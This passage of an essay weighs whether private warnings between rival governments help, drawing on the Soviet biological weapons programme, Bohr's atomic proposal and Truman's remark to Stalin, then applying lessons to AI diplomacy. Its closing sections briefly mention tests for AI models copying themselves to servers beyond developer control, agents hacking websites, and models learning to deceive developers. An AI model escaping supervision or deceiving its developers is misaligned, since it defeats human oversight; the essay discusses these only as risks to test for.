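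An odd detail is often the most informative. Suppose the virologists proposed that laboratories report accidents within 36 hours, as a compromise between 24 and 48. An observer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Belmar's health ministry will use their paper. A ministry that used it would choose 36 hours half the time, while a ministry working alone would do so one time in fifty. If Belmar adopts a 36-hour rule, the observer should raise his estimate that the ministry used the paper to 86 per cent. If Belmar instead adopts a 24-hour rule, which a ministry working alone would choose 60 per cent of the time and a ministry using the paper 30 per cent of the time, his estimate should fall to 11 per cent, although the virologists could still claim that Belmar had followed their advice to set a deadline.

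Several other signs are worth looking for, and all of them have alternative explanations.

| What Belmar does | Why it might be a sign of transfer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials send the participants further questions | Someone read the report and wanted more | They are collecting intelligence on Arvia |
| A new regulation uses a definition from the talks | An official borrowed the draft | Both groups took it from the same journal |
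| The government pays its own virologists to test the vaccine | It took the warning seriously enough to check | It had already planned the tests |
| It tightens safety rules at a laboratory that Arvia has never mentioned | It has learned about the danger and is not just placating Arvia | It had an accident of its own |
| Its staff answer the accident telephone during a quarrel over grain | The line matters to Belmar apart from good relations | They want to hear about Arvia's accidents |
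| It keeps the new rules after the participants retire | The idea no longer depends on a few people | Nobody has got round to changing them |

The tests of the vaccine and the stricter rules are the best signs that Belmar has learned rather than merely adapted, but Belmar can easily hide them. An outsider may have to settle for published regulations, job titles, research budgets and how the people who answer the telephone behave.

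Organisers could make their claims more convincing by writing down before a meeting which changes they hope to see, in which ministry and by when. They could leave the list with someone independent and publish it a few years later, including the changes that didn't happen. They should also write down what would persuade them to stop, such as five years in which no official on either side asked about their work.

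## When the other government conceals or exploits

Belmar can fake most of the signs that a warning has worked, and Arvia can end up worse off than if it had kept its virologist at home. Suppose Belmar's president thanks the virologist, announces new safety rules and moves the dangerous work to a building with a vaccine company's name on it. His scientists keep attending the meetings, where they learn what Arvia fears and roughly how far Arvia's research has got. He asks for modern equipment in return for his cooperation, and foreign newspapers praise him.

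A friendly answer does little to rule out cheating, because a president who intends to cheat has nearly as much reason to give one. Any agreement the two leaders reach may also restrain only Arvia, where journalists, legislators or unhappy employees might expose a secret laboratory. McGuire's complaint that China uses safety talks to obtain technology is a version of this argument, and it is especially strong against proposals to trade AI chips for safety measures.

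### A ban without inspections

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the sceptics' best historical case, because the Soviet Union expanded it enormously while agreeing to ban such weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty. Leitenberg (2014) explains in his testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, that American and Soviet negotiators cut the ban on research and the provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. On the day he signed it, Nixon privately called it a "silly biological warfare thing which doesn't mean anything", according to Hoffman (2011) in *The Dead Hand*.

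The Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev had approved the expansion at the end of 1971. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, was one of its main advocates. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a memorandum, known only at second hand, in which he urged the leaders to use new genetic techniques to make weapons. He seems to have wanted money for Soviet biology, which was far behind the West's. He supposedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

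The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 sites under several ministries and a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. According to Hoffman, one plant in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tons of anthrax for weapons within eight months of an order from Moscow. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013), summarizing a history of the programme by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describe the layers of secrecy. Local people were told that a Biopreparat institute did civilian work, and many employees were told that it worked on defence against biological weapons. At one institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 were cleared to know that the work was offensive, though others could guess.

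The United States had been dishonest too. From about 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons, and after November 1969 a double agent told them that the American programme was continuing in secret. Officials did not end the deception until mid-1971. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. Leitenberg doubts that it affected the Soviet decision, because he found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers or in his interviews.

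Real American restraint doesn't seem to have persuaded the Soviets either. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer institute, and he complained that the visit was superficial. Because the Soviet government hid its own weapons work in medical institutes, it may have found it hard to believe that the American institute was genuine.

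In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven confidential protests, according to the University of Maryland, and Soviet diplomats replied that the protests were harming the Biological Weapons Convention or destroying détente.

### The démarche of May 1990

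Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. He described a network of secret laboratories that employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to Wright's 2001 obituary, *Vladimir Pasechnik*. The British shared his account with the Americans.

As officials in Moscow prepared for questions, they argued over what to tell the West. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) traces the argument through papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a member of the Central Committee's staff. On 5 January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West that it was investigating the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that an exchange would contradict all the Soviet Union's past statements that it had never had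 biological weapons. Within a day the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the proposal.

On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint démarche saying that they knew of a large secret programme and hoped to settle the matter without public discussion. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme. On 17 May the American secretary of state, James Baker, gave the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper on it in the back of a limousine, with only two interpreters present. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would check.

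President George H. W. Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Margaret Thatcher did so in Moscow on 8 June. Gorbachev told her that there apparently were facilities working in this field, "but not quite in this direction". Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought Karpov at the foreign ministry the written Soviet reply to the démarche. As Alibekov remembered it, Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

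Shevardnadze gave Baker a fuller answer on 1 August. Officials had drafted it in Zaikov's office, and the talking points survive under the title *Biological weapons*. Shevardnadze was to say that "we have no biological weapons", but also offer visits to any site the Americans had named and invite American scientists to work there. He alluded to the episode in his memoirs, adding that "lying is always unproductive".

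The offer led to long negotiations and then, in January 1991, to the first American and British visits. The visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived. In March, Baker told Gorbachev that the programme was colossal, and Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior Americans or Britons pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the programme.

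These approaches were accusations, and the Soviet government already knew that plague and smallpox were dangerous. They are therefore a poor test of whether a warning can teach a leader something, but they are strong evidence of what a closed government may do when a rival privately asks it to give up something it values and can hide.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. He banned the work by decree on 11 April 1992. The newspaper Izvestiya concluded in a headline about the ban that "work was under way and we were deceived", according to CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

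More defectors, including Alibekov, who became known in America as Ken Alibek, reported that the work was continuing. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States signed a Trilateral Statement in Moscow. In it, Russia acknowledged the violation and promised access to its defence ministry's biological sites.

Visits took place until 1994 and confirmed British and American suspicions about the programme, but they gave no access to the Russian military laboratories. The agreement made visits reciprocal, which the British had opposed, and Russian negotiators used this to demand access to American military medical laboratories overseas. They also insisted on settling definitions and rules for visits before anyone could enter a military site, and military officials reversed concessions that Russian diplomats had made. The talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, the three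 main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

### Who deceived whom

Deception by the leader is the simplest explanation of why the private approaches failed. Gorbachev knew at least part of the truth once he had Zaikov's letter, so he was lying when he suggested ten months later that it might be fantasy. What he knew earlier is less clear. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove with "absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of an illegal programme, and that the Politburo had been discussing it since November 1986, but Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before the letter is unclear.

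Gorbachev's own officials were also deceiving him. Zaikov's letter gave a selective account of the programme and claimed that the Americans had one too. The University of Maryland names only four men who knew everything: Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of the KGB. Yet it also describes the military lying to Gorbachev and the KGB controlling what he learned. I think he most likely knew the programme existed but not how much of it was still running, which would reconcile these claims. He also did not control the programme very well. The Politburo had planned to destroy the weapon stocks within about eighteen months, but the military and Biopreparat obtained repeated extensions.

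Hoffman lists nine possible reasons why Gorbachev failed to stop the programme. Several concern power or priorities rather than knowledge: he was losing authority after 1989, he cared more about nuclear weapons, and he may not have wanted to fight the people who ran the laboratories. He had made the generals give up tens of thousands of tanks, so he could overrule them when he tried hard. But by late 1990 he was relying on the military and the KGB, and in August 1991 Yazov and Kryuchkov joined the coup against him.

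Yeltsin's experience helps separate these explanations. He had not spent two years denying the programme, one of his deputies had given him a good report on it, and he had publicly banned it. If a lying or ignorant leader had been the main obstacle, the problem should have ended in 1992. But Yeltsin soon complained that officials were stonewalling his deputies, and the men who ran the programme kept their jobs even though he had promised to dismiss them. Leitenberg also thinks Yeltsin did not care very much, and a sincere leader who pays little attention may be no more useful to the sender of a warning than a dishonest one.

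The programme stayed hidden because verification was weak. The convention did not provide for inspections, and it allowed defensive research, which uses much of the same equipment as weapons work. A visitor who sees a 20,000-litre fermenter can't tell from its size whether it is for vaccine or anthrax. The best evidence that inspections could have changed Soviet behaviour is that in November 1986 the Politburo began planning to destroy its biological weapons stocks because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign visitors. But it intended to keep the research, which was easier to disguise. Inspections might therefore have led the Soviet Union to give up its stocks while continuing to violate the convention.

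I think cheating was safe until 1989 mainly because verification was weak, and the programme outlasted its exposure mainly because the generals acted independently. Gorbachev's lies matter most in between, when Western leaders had good evidence and his attention but got false answers. Better inspections might have exposed those lies sooner, but they could not have given him control of the laboratories.

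### Whether publicity would have achieved more

Western leaders wanted to end the programme without hurting Gorbachev. *Planning a Plague*, a 1993 Newsweek article, quotes a senior American official who recalled telling the Soviets that "we had no desire to embarrass him". Western leaders also wanted other things from Gorbachev, and the Camp David summit was mostly about the future of Europe, German unification, the Soviet economy and the Baltic republics, according to National Security Archive (2020). The British record of Thatcher's talk with him six days later covers about fifteen subjects, including Lithuania, a royal visit and the embassy's residence, according to its catalogue entry in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union*.

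Thatcher was apparently less worried about Gorbachev's position than the Americans were. Her private secretary wrote in a letter that day that she found him "seemingly well in control of events" (Powell, 1990, *Prime Minister's Meeting with President Gorbachev in the Kremlin*). If Soviet records are right, Bush also weakened the accusation by telling Gorbachev that he was not sure about it, which invited Gorbachev to deny it.

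The case for publicity is that silence made denial easy. Gorbachev could say one thing to Baker and another to Yazov, and no Soviet newspaper would ask him which was true. Many Soviet scientists might have objected if they had known. Some at Biopreparat later claimed that nobody had told them about the convention, and when it came into force, Pravda reported the event without printing the articles that said what it banned. A public accusation backed by Pasechnik's evidence would have reached some of these scientists.

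The Americans had already tried accusing Moscow publicly in the 1980s. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, an illustrated booklet from the Defense Intelligence Agency, accused it of developing biological weapons. The Reagan administration also accused it of supplying a toxin called "yellow rain" for use in South-East Asia. Many scientists rejected that charge, and it made the administration's better-founded ones easier to dismiss. Soviet officials denied everything and accused the Americans in return.

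If London and Washington had gone public in 1990, they would have had a much better witness, and foreign visitors might have been admitted earlier. I doubt publicity would have closed the programme, because Yeltsin's public confession and decree did not open the military laboratories. It could also have strengthened hardliners who thought Gorbachev was giving everything away, and endangered the agreements on nuclear and conventional weapons that he was actually carrying out. It would probably have been better to keep the matter private at first but set a date after which London and Washington would go public. Gorbachev could then have changed course without losing face, but he could not have denied the programme indefinitely.

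### Scientists as cover and as messengers

Soviet authorities had used scientists and peace campaigners to spread false claims about biological weapons since the Korean War. In 1952 the World Peace Council, which the Soviet Union largely financed and directed, sponsored a commission of scientists under the British biochemist Joseph Needham. The commission visited China and North Korea and endorsed the charge that American aircraft were spreading disease. The charge was fraudulent, according to the University of Maryland's account of Central Committee documents from the spring of 1953. The commission members may well have been sincere, which would have made them more convincing.

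The clearest example from the Gorbachev years is a meeting in Moscow on 8 and 9 October 1986. Minutes kept by the National Academy of Sciences (1986) describe friendly talks between American and Soviet scientists on preventing biological weapons. Ovchinnikov's institute hosted the talks, though he was abroad and sent his regrets. The institute's present director has said it was one of those chosen to carry out the programme's secret decrees.

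The minutes contain most of what a sceptic would predict:

- A false account. A doctor named Nikiforov, who had treated victims at Sverdlovsk, lectured for two hours on tainted meat and showed slides of autopsies.
- A request for a concession. Andrei Mirzabekov, a molecular biologist, said that the first step towards confidence should be for the United States to relax its limits on Soviet access to biotechnology.
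- Propaganda. A political scientist named Schvedkov praised Soviet nuclear proposals at length, pointed to American military spending on biology, and said he did not think anyone was violating the convention.

The Soviet account of Sverdlovsk largely convinced Joshua Lederberg, the Nobel laureate who led the American group and had advised his government during the negotiation of the convention. In a memorandum written two weeks later, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance* (1986), he judged the account "very likely to be true" and advised Washington to stop citing the epidemic as important evidence of a violation. He also urged it to view scientific cooperation favorably. But he did not conclude that the Soviet Union was innocent, and he wanted Washington to keep pressing it about secret military laboratories.

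Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had heard a similar briefing that August. He explains in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986) that he was invited partly through Pugwash, whose secretary general passed his request to a Soviet ambassador. After the briefing, Meselson offered to review the Soviet officials' paper and submit it to an English-language journal.

Meselson had noticed an important clue years earlier. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls reading in a Soviet veterinary article about four villages with anthrax among their animals, and seeing that the villages lay in a straight line. At the time, he thought a highway might explain it. In 1992 he led a team to the city, and the team's study found that the human victims lay along the same line, downwind of the military laboratory. Meselson had helped make the lie credible, but he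 kept investigating and eventually exposed it.

Defenders of these contacts reply that the exchanges also brought ideas to Moscow, including to Gorbachev's physicists. The contacts opened some military sites as well. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes several visits to secret sites, including one in July 1989, when Velikhov took American scientists aboard the *Slava*, a Soviet warship, where they photographed the warhead of a cruise missile.

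Both accounts are true, but one concerns missile defence and the other biological weapons. Independent physicists understood the evidence on missile defence, and one of them could reach Gorbachev. But the biologist with the most influence on the leaders had promoted the biological weapons programme, and some of the scientists who met Lederberg had first heard about Sverdlovsk while preparing for his visit. A delegate who doesn't know that his country has a programme can't argue against it at home, even if he agrees with his visitors. Before relying on such a meeting, a foreigner should try to find out whether anyone present both knows the facts and is in a position to object to them.

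### Warnings that need no trust

The Soviet record is less discouraging for warnings about accidents than for bans on weapons. In 1937 the deputy director of the main Soviet germ weapons institute unknowingly infected himself with plague, travelled to Moscow to report on his work and infected two other people. All three died. According to Zilinskas, the Kremlin decided that the institute was endangering the capital and moved it to an island in a lake some 350 kilometres away. The move did not depend on a foreign request or on inspections to verify it.

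A warning is self-enforcing when the recipient gains by acting on it whatever anyone else does. Suppose Belmar's laboratory has a one-in-twenty chance of an accident that would cost 1,000, for an expected loss of 50. The virologist explains that better air filters, at a cost of 5, would cut the chance to one in a hundred. Fitting them saves the president an expected 35, even if he despises Arvia and Arvia does nothing about its own filters. He needs to believe that the filters would reduce the risk, which his own people can test, but Arvia doesn't need to believe him.

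Under a ban, the president may gain most by cheating while Arvia complies. Suppose a secret weapon is worth 20 to him, and if it is discovered he would lose the weapon and a further 30 through sanctions and disgrace. He will cheat unless the chance of discovery is above 40 per cent. If he expects only quiet complaints, and the further loss is 2, the chance must be above about 91 per cent to deter him.

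A leader who has come to fear his own programme may be in a third position, wanting to stop but afraid to do so alone. The leader in an earlier example expected a net loss of 40 if he continued and 60 if he stopped while his rival went on. If he would lose nothing when both stopped, he should stop if he thinks the chance of his rival stopping too is greater than one in three.

| What Arvia asks of Belmar | What Belmar's president prefers | What makes it work |
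|---|---|---|
| Fit better filters | To fit them, whatever Arvia does | Evidence that his own engineers can check |
| Stop a programme that he now fears | To stop if Arvia stops | Moderate confidence that Arvia is stopping |
| Give up a weapon that he still values | To cheat while Arvia complies | A good chance of discovery and a serious penalty |

The Biological Weapons Convention belongs in the last row. The Soviet leaders wanted the weapons and faced a small chance of discovery. When the British and Americans discovered the programme, they at first responded only by raising it in private. Diplomats later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, so open political systems can resist inspections too.

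The accident at Sverdlovsk belongs mainly in the first row. Alibek later wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. If a foreign engineer had privately explained how to prevent this, the Soviet army could have used the advice without admitting anything, and people in Sverdlovsk might have lived. But the army would also have had a safer place to make anthrax. A warning that requires no trust can achieve only the aims that the sender and recipient already share. The sender therefore has to decide whether a safer secret programme is better than a dangerous one.

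## Whether a warning can speed up an arms race

A leader may believe a warning completely and respond by building the dangerous technology faster. When the Arvian virologist tells Belmar's president that her virus infects vaccinated people, his health minister and his generals both understand her correctly. The minister thinks of an outbreak at home, while the generals realise that Arvia's vaccines would be useless against the virus. Explaining why a technology is dangerous often means explaining why it is powerful, and a leader who wants power may then invest in it.

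A warning speeds up an arms race if it raises the leader's estimate of the technology's value by more than it raises the damage he expects. In an earlier example, a weapons programme was worth 10 to a leader, and a warning gave him reason to stop by raising his expected loss from accidents from 1 to 50. But if the same warning also convinces him that the weapon would be worth 100, his expected net gain rises from 9 to 50, and he wants the weapon more than he did before the warning.

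What he does depends partly on what the warning gives away.

- Possibility: Belmar's scientists may never have tried to make a virus that defeats the vaccine because they thought it couldn't be done. Now they know that the money would not be wasted.
- Method: if the virologist names the mutation responsible, she saves them years of failed experiments.
- A rival's interest: if Arvia's government sent her, the president may infer that Arvia is working on the virus too and might get there first.

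An envoy who warns a leader about a dangerous technology can easily keep the method for building it to herself. It is harder to avoid revealing that the technology is possible, unless he already knows. She can hardly hide her government's interest in it, because her visit shows that interest.

### How secrecy alerted Soviet physicists

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of all three effects. In 1939, physicists in several countries saw that nuclear fission might make a bomb possible, and some of the method was in open journals. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee from Germany working in Britain, wondered whether to publish his paper on calculating critical mass, the amount of material that an explosive chain reaction needs, but he did publish it. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the paper to estimate that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material,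 the historian David Holloway says in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, before they could publish the result, and most Soviet work on fission stopped.

By then American scientists had begun to withhold their own results from publication. Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving with the Soviet air force, followed uranium research in his spare moments and found that foreign articles had disappeared, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. He concluded that other countries had classified the subject because they were building a bomb. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* quotes, in translation, his warning that once the West had a bomb, "there will be no time to decide who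 was guilty" of having abandoned the work.

Silence can be quite strong evidence. Suppose Flerov started with a 10 per cent belief that the Americans had a secret bomb project, and that the articles had a 90 per cent chance of disappearing if they did and a 5 per cent chance if they didn't. The missing articles should then have raised his belief to 67 per cent. But physicists were also leaving their laboratories to work on radar and other weapons. If this made silence 30 per cent likely without a bomb project, his belief should have risen only to 25 per cent. Flerov was right, but he was more confident than the journals alone could justify.

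His letter probably did not start the Soviet project, and Stalin may never have seen it. A Soviet spy in Britain had already obtained a secret report to the British government, which concluded that a bomb was feasible and would need about 25 pounds of enriched uranium and a few years of work. The report reached Moscow in October 1941, but nobody acted on it for almost a year because the German army was approaching the city and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the British had planted it. Högselius and Klüppelberg argue in *Bomb geographies* that such reports eventually overturned a Soviet assumption that nobody could develop the weapon in the foreseeable future. On 28 September 1942 Stalin signed the State Defense Committee decree *On the Organization of Work on Uranium*, which revived the research and asked for a report on whether a bomb was possible.

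Historians disagree about who persuaded Stalin. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a review of Holloway's main book, credits Beria with first telling Stalin of the British and American plans, in early 1942. Either way, Soviet spies had learned of the project despite the secrecy, and at least one Soviet physicist had inferred its existence from the secrecy itself.

### Bohr's proposal

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the American and British atomic bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, described Bohr's response in lectures that The New York Review of Books later published. Bohr knew enough about the Soviet Union to expect that its alliance with the United States and Britain would not outlast the war. He also thought other countries would find a bomb much easier to build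 in 1953 or 1963 than the Americans did in 1943. He therefore expected an arms race unless the allies agreed on how to control the weapon before anyone used it.

*Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) made public a memorandum of July 1944 in which Bohr argued that any temporary advantage from the bomb might matter less than "a perpetual menace to human security". He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to speak privately to Stalin about the common danger. The allies would then work out safeguards and offer the Soviet Union a share in the industrial uses of atomic energy. They might explain the bomb to the public only after that. The first conversation would have revealed that the project existed and that its owners were worried, but it would not have required anyone to hand over a design.

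Bohr's proposed safeguards were much more demanding. He wanted every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, open to international control, because a country could otherwise prepare a bomb in secret. He understood that such openness was out of character for the Soviet government, but hoped the offer might change its outlook.

Bohr had good access at first. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, raised Bohr's ideas with Roosevelt early in 1944, and the president sent back an encouraging message for Bohr to take to London. There Bohr learned that the Soviet embassy was holding a letter for him from the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, an old acquaintance, inviting him to work in the Soviet Union. Bohr concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems and politely declined.

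Bohr's meeting with Churchill that spring went badly. Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered, and Bohr hardly got to speak. In late August he had a long talk with Roosevelt that greatly encouraged him. He then sent a note suggesting that scientists who had trusted one another before the war could help prepare the ground. Oppenheimer thought the note may have done harm, presumably because it made Bohr seem to want to discuss the bomb with Russian friends.

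In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, Roosevelt and Churchill (1944) rejected the idea that "the world should be informed" and agreed to maintain the utmost secrecy. They also agreed that, after careful consideration, they might use the bomb against Japan. They wanted enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he was "responsible for no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

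Oppenheimer thought Churchill and Roosevelt had misunderstood Bohr, who wanted to tell Stalin privately, not the world. Churchill would probably have refused that too. But the officials who knew most about security were less worried about Bohr than Churchill was. In Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, wrote a few days later that he and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, saw little danger of Bohr being indiscreet about the project's more secret parts. The suspicion still ended Bohr's communication with Roosevelt.

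Bohr tried again in March 1945 with a memorandum arguing that an approach to Moscow after the weapon was nearly ready would look like coercion, and that no great nation would give in to that. Roosevelt died the next month, and Oppenheimer did not know whether the president had read it.

### What Truman told Stalin

A committee advising the new president, Harry Truman, on atomic energy came to accept a small part of Bohr's idea. On 21 June 1945 it agreed that Truman should talk to Stalin about the bomb at the Potsdam conference the following month. American scientists tested the first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July. On 24 July, after a formal session of the conference, Truman walked round the table to speak to Stalin.

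Nobody has found an official record of what Truman and Stalin said, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editor's Note*. Truman recalled that he casually mentioned "a new weapon of unusual destructive force". He said Stalin showed no special interest and said he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Churchill, watching from about five yards away, thought Stalin seemed delighted. The British foreign secretary remembered Stalin saying only "thank you", while Stalin's interpreter remembered him only nodding.

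Truman wrote on the back of a photograph now in the Truman Library (1945) that Stalin "didn't realize what I was talking about!" He was almost certainly wrong. According to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*, Stalin had known about the atomic bomb project for about three years longer than Truman had. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had been sending Moscow details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. Soviet agents had also reported that the Americans would test it on or about 10 July, and Stalin may have received their report just before he left for Potsdam.

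The remark gave Stalin very little technical information, but it announced American strength and left out everything Bohr had wanted Truman to say. Truman told a suspicious ally that America had a powerful new weapon, without warning that it endangered both countries or suggesting that they discuss how to control it.

### What Stalin ordered

Until August 1945 the Soviet project was small. In a September 1944 letter held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, pleaded with Beria for more support and reminded him of "the colossal development of this work abroad". In May 1945 the two men asked Stalin for about 400 more staff, including support workers. Holloway estimates that the whole effort then employed at most about a thousand people.

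Three Soviet officials who were at Potsdam wrote in their memoirs that Stalin responded to Truman's remark by saying that the Soviet project would have to speed up. A Russian historian who attended as a junior official claimed to have overheard Stalin sending an order to that effect. A 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books gives this claim little weight because the historian's own book contains many serious errors.

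Hiroshima had a much clearer effect. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a special committee on atomic energy, with Kurchatov and Kapitsa among its nine members. The following January Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, using essentially the American design that Fuchs had described. By 1951 the project had over 600,000 people working on it, most of them mining uranium or building plants.

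| What reached Moscow | What it revealed | What Soviet scientists or leaders did |
|---|---|---|
| Peierls's paper on critical mass | Part of the method | Two physicists estimated the size of a bomb |
| The secret British report, October 1941 | Possibility, method and a rival's interest | Nothing for almost a year, then a small project |
| Missing journal articles, by 1942 | A rival's interest | Flerov wrote to Stalin |
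| Fuchs's reports from Los Alamos | Method | They copied the American design |
| Truman's remark, July 1945 | That the United States had the weapon | Possibly an order to hurry |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | That the bomb worked and the United States would use it | A crash programme within two weeks |

Stalin responded weakly to reports about the bomb and strongly once it was used. This is mildly reassuring for anyone considering a warning, since reports alone seem to have done little to speed up the race. But until May 1945 the Soviet Union was fighting for survival against Germany and had few people or materials to spare. A leader at peace might respond to the same reports much faster.

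### Would telling Stalin earlier have prevented the race?

The best argument for Bohr's plan is that Stalin already knew the Americans were building a bomb, so a private approach would have revealed little except their willingness to talk. It would also have reached him before he had seen an American bomb destroy a city. After Hiroshima, he treated the bomb mainly as an American way to put pressure on him, and he decided to look tough in return. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the American and Soviet governments did not substantively discuss what the weapon meant for them.

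However, Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb whatever anyone told him. The 1995 review concludes that he saw American proposals for international control as a way to make the American monopoly permanent, and that he would have rejected them even with better terms. Bohr's safeguards would also have required him to open a country whose government depended on secrecy. And he might have taken an early approach as a threat, because telling another government about a weapons project can easily sound like claiming an advantage over it.

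Telling Stalin about the atomic bomb earlier could have sped up the Soviet project. Beria distrusted the spies' reports because they seemed too good, and an official approach from Washington would have confirmed them. Stalin might then have started his crash programme in 1944. But it could not have gone very fast, because in August 1945 the Soviet Union still didn't know where it would find enough uranium. Most of its early supply came from Eastern Europe, particularly from deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany whose size it discovered only in 1946.

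Holloway largely agreed with Bohr when he began his research but ended up disagreeing. He finds it very hard to believe that Stalin would have seen the bomb as a common threat that called for cooperation, and he notes that Truman didn't see it that way either. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly that both countries were working on a terrible new weapon and would have to discuss how to handle it, which might have left less bitterness. This assessment seems about right, though the benefit would have been much smaller than Bohr hoped.

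Soviet documents show when the British report arrived, what Kurchatov thought of it, how many people he asked for and when Stalin signed the decrees. They cannot show what Stalin would have done if Roosevelt had approached him in 1944. What he thought at Potsdam is also uncertain, because the evidence consists of memoirs, and Soviet officials had good reason to remember him as calm and well informed.

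### What a briefing on AI can give away

An American who warns a Chinese official about AI reveals much less about what can be built than Roosevelt would have by giving a similar warning about the atomic bomb. Companies in both countries sell their models to the public, and researchers publish tests of what the models can do. American executives openly describe their plans to build systems more capable than people. The official therefore already knows about the technology and American interest in it. The main exceptions are abilities that a company has seen only in its unreleased systems.

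Revealing methods is a more serious concern. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes two ways unofficial talks could do damage. One is proliferation, in which participants spread knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or dual-use abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. The other is unintended capabilities disclosure, in which participants reveal, against their government's wishes, how far their country or company has progressed.

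Safety research can cause proliferation because it often makes systems more useful. For instance, training models on people's ratings of their answers makes the models easier to control and therefore better products. Some research on how models work internally also seems to have helped other researchers build models that can process longer texts.

Tests for dangerous abilities raise the problem Sheehan pointed out. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester tries hard to get that help from it, using carefully chosen instructions or extra training. Guest and Williams consider it safer to share methods of testing for evasive abilities, such as a model copying itself to a server its developer doesn't control. A rival could use a model that helps make weapons, but it is harder to see what he would gain from one that escapes his supervision.

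This distinction is useful but less clear than it looks. Guest and Williams acknowledge that methods for testing whether a model can act alone might help people build better AI agents. Some evasive abilities are also offensive, because an agent that can break out of its developer's computers could probably break into someone else's, as OpenAI's agents did when they hacked into websites.

Participants can also reveal capabilities without mentioning them. If an American spends most of a meeting on AI-designed pathogens, his hosts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an American company has built a system that can design them. They may conclude the same if he lets slip that a company has suddenly tightened its security. Abruptly refusing to discuss a subject can also reveal something, as Flerov's inference from the missing articles shows.

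It is less clear whether such disclosures make governments race harder. Guest and Williams compare two formal models. In one, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors who know more about each other's progress take greater risks. In the other, by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager, this happens only when a small lead makes a competitor much more likely to win. Disclosure could even calm a race if a government had been overestimating its rival, as security officials who plan for the worst often do. Guest and Williams therefore think a government has firmer grounds to worry about how a rival might use the information than about intensifying the race.

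### How organisers can limit the damage

The simplest precaution is to discuss only published research. A participant can use published experiments to explain how a model might learn to deceive its developers, and this gives away almost nothing. Guest and Williams also suggest discussing rules for testing, such as how much access an outside auditor needs, and technical subjects that would do little to make a model more capable. These include detecting unusual behaviour, discouraging systems from seeking power, and preventing accidents when several AI systems interact. After a meeting, organisers can debrief participants to find out whether they came away with an exaggerated idea of the other side's progress.

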